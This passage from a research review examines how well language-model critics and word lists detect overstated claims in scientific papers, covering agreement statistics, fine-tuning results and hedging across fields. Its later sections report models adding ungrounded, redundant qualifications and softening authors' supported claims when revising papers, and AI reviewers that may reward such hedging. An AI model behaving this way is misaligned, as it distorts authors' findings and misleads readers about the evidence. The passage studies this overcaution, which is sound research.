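For certainty, Wührl and colleagues report an average correlation between annotators of 0.44, so a detector's measured correlation would be its true correlation multiplied by 0.66, the square root of 0.44. A critic with a true correlation of 0.90 would score 0.60, and a word list with a true correlation of 0.60 would score 0.40, which shrinks the gap between them from 0.30 to 0.20. A narrow gap on natural claims is therefore weaker evidence that the critic copies the list than the same gap on well-made synthetic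 pairs. Averaging several annotators' ratings raises $R$ and restores some of the lost gap.

### Overstated claims in machine-learning papers

The largest recent test on natural claims takes evidence into account. James and colleagues extracted 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers from two machine-learning conferences. Eight language models selected passages, tables and figures from the rest of each paper as evidence, then scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). They scored each claim once from the paper alone and again with each peer review of the paper. The reference score for each test claim is the average of these scores.

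No human labelled the full dataset. Two evaluators with doctoral-level training rated 30 claims with their evidence, and their ratings agreed with the automatic scores at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. If alpha behaves roughly like a correlation, the 95% confidence interval for 30 claims is about 0.33 to 0.80. James and colleagues drew the 30 claims from the full range of scores. Agreement is easier to reach on a sample with many extreme cases, so it may be lower on ordinary claims.

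In another check, the models scored claims again after seeing peer reviews. 73% of the scores for claims first rated below 0.3 went up, and 79% for claims first rated above 0.7 went down. Extreme scores are partly due to chance, so a second noisy score would tend to fall closer to the middle even without the reviews. This makes it hard to tell whether the reviews calibrated the scores, as James and colleagues suggest.

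The main results use the concordance correlation coefficient. If a model's scores $x$ and the reference scores $y$ have correlation $r$, standard deviations $s_x$ and $s_y$, and means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, it is

$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2 r s_x s_y}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2}.$$

This equals the ordinary correlation when both sets of scores have the same mean and spread, and is closer to zero otherwise. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that can read images. The last column is calculated from the other two.

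| Version | CCC | Correlation | CCC divided by correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.323 | 0.428 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned with text evidence | 0.529 | 0.593 | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuned with text and images | 0.578 | 0.649 | 0.89 |

Fine-tuning with text raised the coefficient by a factor of 1.64. Better correlation accounted for a factor of 1.39, and putting the scores on the right scale accounted for the remaining 1.18. Adding images improved only the correlation. GPT-5-mini, a larger commercial model that had no training on these scores, had a correlation of 0.587, almost the same as the fine-tuned text version. So with only instructions, a more capable model could do much of what the small model learned from fine-tuning.

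The text-only models saw no images, but they still saw the written evidence, so they aren't a claim-only baseline. James and colleagues comment that the strong performance of these models shows that linguistic cues capture part of the signal. It can't show this, because the models could have been using the results and methods described in the text. Neither the main tables nor the appendices include a claim-only model or a word list.

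One appendix suggests that a word list would detect some of these overstatements. Claims with higher overstatement scores more often contained words such as "will" and "guaranteed", "fully" and "completely", or exact quantities. Words such as "show", "demonstrate" and "verify" became slightly less common as the scores rose. "Demonstrate" is a standard booster, so a list that gave every booster the same weight would lose accuracy on these claims. A list with a separate weight for each word would be a fairer comparison.

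Any such success could be partly circular. The eight models were prompted with a definition of overclaiming as "rhetorical exaggeration" and instructed to point out exaggerated wording, so they may have scored a claim higher because it contained "completely", regardless of the evidence.

Adding the missing baseline would cost very little, but the choice of measure matters. If a researcher fits a word list to the training scores by ordinary linear regression, its predictions cluster around the average. For a list with correlation $r$, the expected coefficient is then

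$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2r^2}{1+r^2}.$$

A list with a correlation of 0.40 would score only 0.28. Stretching its predictions to match the spread of the training scores would raise that score to about 0.40 without changing how the list ranks the claims. Comparing plain correlations avoids the problem.

### One claim in four wordings

James and colleagues also tested their best model on four wordings of a published claim about how training moves a language model's internal representations of text. They wrote the variants by hand and kept the evidence fixed. The last column below comes from a minimal word list with "suggest" as a hedge and "prove" as a booster.

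| Key words in the claim | Model's score | Boosters minus hedges |
|---|---|---|
| "observations suggest", "one of several dynamics" | 0.10 | −1 |
| "We find", "directed towards the origin" | 0.20 | 0 |
| "consistent inward movement", "clarifies" | 0.60 | 0 |
| "formally prove", "converge at the origin" | 0.85 | +1 |

The model's scores are sensible. The evidence consists of experiments, with no formal proof, so the last version is the most overstated. But the two-word list also ranks the top and bottom versions correctly. A strength judge that ignored the evidence would produce the same order, since a formal proof is a stronger claim than a suggestive observation. The test therefore can't distinguish a good critic from a strength judge or a cue counter.

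The middle of the table is slightly more informative. The list gives the second and third versions the same score, and if it counted "indicate" as a hedge, the third would tie with the weakest version. The model gave the third version a much higher score. It may have detected that the evidence doesn't show which regions the training "clarifies", or it may have learned to associate words like "consistent" with high scores.

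The model's written reasons do include the evidence. The reason given for the last version was that the results were empirical and didn't amount to a proof. That would be good support if the reasons had shaped the score, but the fine-tuning prompt put the score before the reasons. Swapping the evidence would settle whether the score depends on it. If it does, the score for "formally prove" should drop sharply when the paper contains the proof.

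The case study also returns to planted edits, since James and colleagues wrote the variants themselves. Their natural claims are the more valuable part of the work but still lack the baseline that would show how much of the score depends on wording.

### Hedging by field

Anyone who uses a word list assumes that a hedge means about the same thing wherever it appears. Thelwall found that boosters were more common in the journals where hedges were rarer, such as the mathematics journal, which gives some reason to doubt this assumption across fields. A mathematician who writes "we prove" usually has a proof. With one threshold for all fields, a list would wrongly flag many such claims and could miss a clinical paper that overstated a weak trial but included a single "may".

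Thelwall's language model also rated how strongly each article stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In the six journals outside the humanities and social sciences, it rated the discussion as the most cautious. The strength of the claim therefore varied between sections even though the evidence for it was the same. However, the model may have rated the discussion lower because authors list their limitations there.

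The kind of distortion also varies by field. Among the pairs that Wührl and colleagues studied, reports on computer science became more certain in 43.5% of cases, compared with 29% to 32% in the other three fields. They became more general in 42.9% of cases, compared with 58.8% in psychology. A list of hedges and boosters would therefore have more changes to detect in computer science than in psychology, and the gap between the list and a critic could differ between the two fields for that reason alone.

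Pooling data from different fields can even reverse the relationship between boosters and overstatement. Suppose mathematicians use more boosters than clinical researchers but overstate fewer of their claims. In the combined data, sound claims could contain more boosters than overstated ones, even if the opposite was true within each field. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the critic and the list within each field before averaging the results.

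### Hedging by language models

The same problem arises between authors, and some recent language models are extreme cases. Liao and colleagues asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from pre-ChatGPT computer science papers so that each would hold up under peer review. They then counted ungrounded qualifications, meaning sentences that restrict or question a claim without support in the text the model was given.

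| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, in paragraphs analysing results | Authors' claims softened, all paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | n/a |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 28% |
| GPT-6-astra | 1.30 | 38% |

Every model wrote about the same experiments, so the differences between these paragraphs come from the models. They also depend on the request. When told only to polish the text, even GPT-6-astra added almost no such qualifications.

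Some of the caution did match the evidence. Two doctoral students checked a sample of GPT-6-astra's rewrites against the full papers and agreed that 18 changes retracted a claim. Eight of these concerned claims that both judged overstated or contradicted by the paper, eight concerned explanations of results, and none concerned a claim that both judged supported. The added qualifications were less useful. The students checked 60 of them, from three models, and both called 36 redundant, often because the original sentence had already limited the claim. A redundant hedge lowers a word list's score but gives a careful reader no new information about the result. GPT-6-astra also wrote phrases such as "do not establish", which a word list would count as confident if it included "establish" as a booster and had no rule for negation.

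*A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (Chang, 2026) shows how much a single instruction can matter. A GPT model expanded 25 short business drafts into formal reports and added 59 defensive statements, a category that includes weakening a supported claim with "may". When instructed that it needn't consider doubts absent from the draft, the model added only one such statement, although the drafts contained the same facts. Another language model did the counting, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the drop is too large to be a counting error.

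Language models used as critics may have a related weakness. Liao and colleagues had two AI reviewers score rewritten paragraphs before and after removing only the ungrounded qualifications. The average soundness score fell by 1.12 points on a ten-point scale. The drop was larger where more words were removed, so lost content may explain part of it. But the drop is also consistent with reviewers that score hedged text higher whether or not the hedges are warranted, and such a critic could pass an overstated claim because qualifications surround it.

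A critic needs to be tested on text from such models before anyone applies it to AI-written reports. The AI-written research reports that Singha Roy and colleagues examined often overstated their sources, while GPT-6-astra tends to add needless caution when asked to prepare a paper for review. If most of the sound claims in a test set came from a cautious model and most of the overstated ones from a bolder model, a critic could score well by recognizing which model wrote each claim. To detect this, the test set should include sound and overstated claims from every model, and each model's claims should be scored separately.
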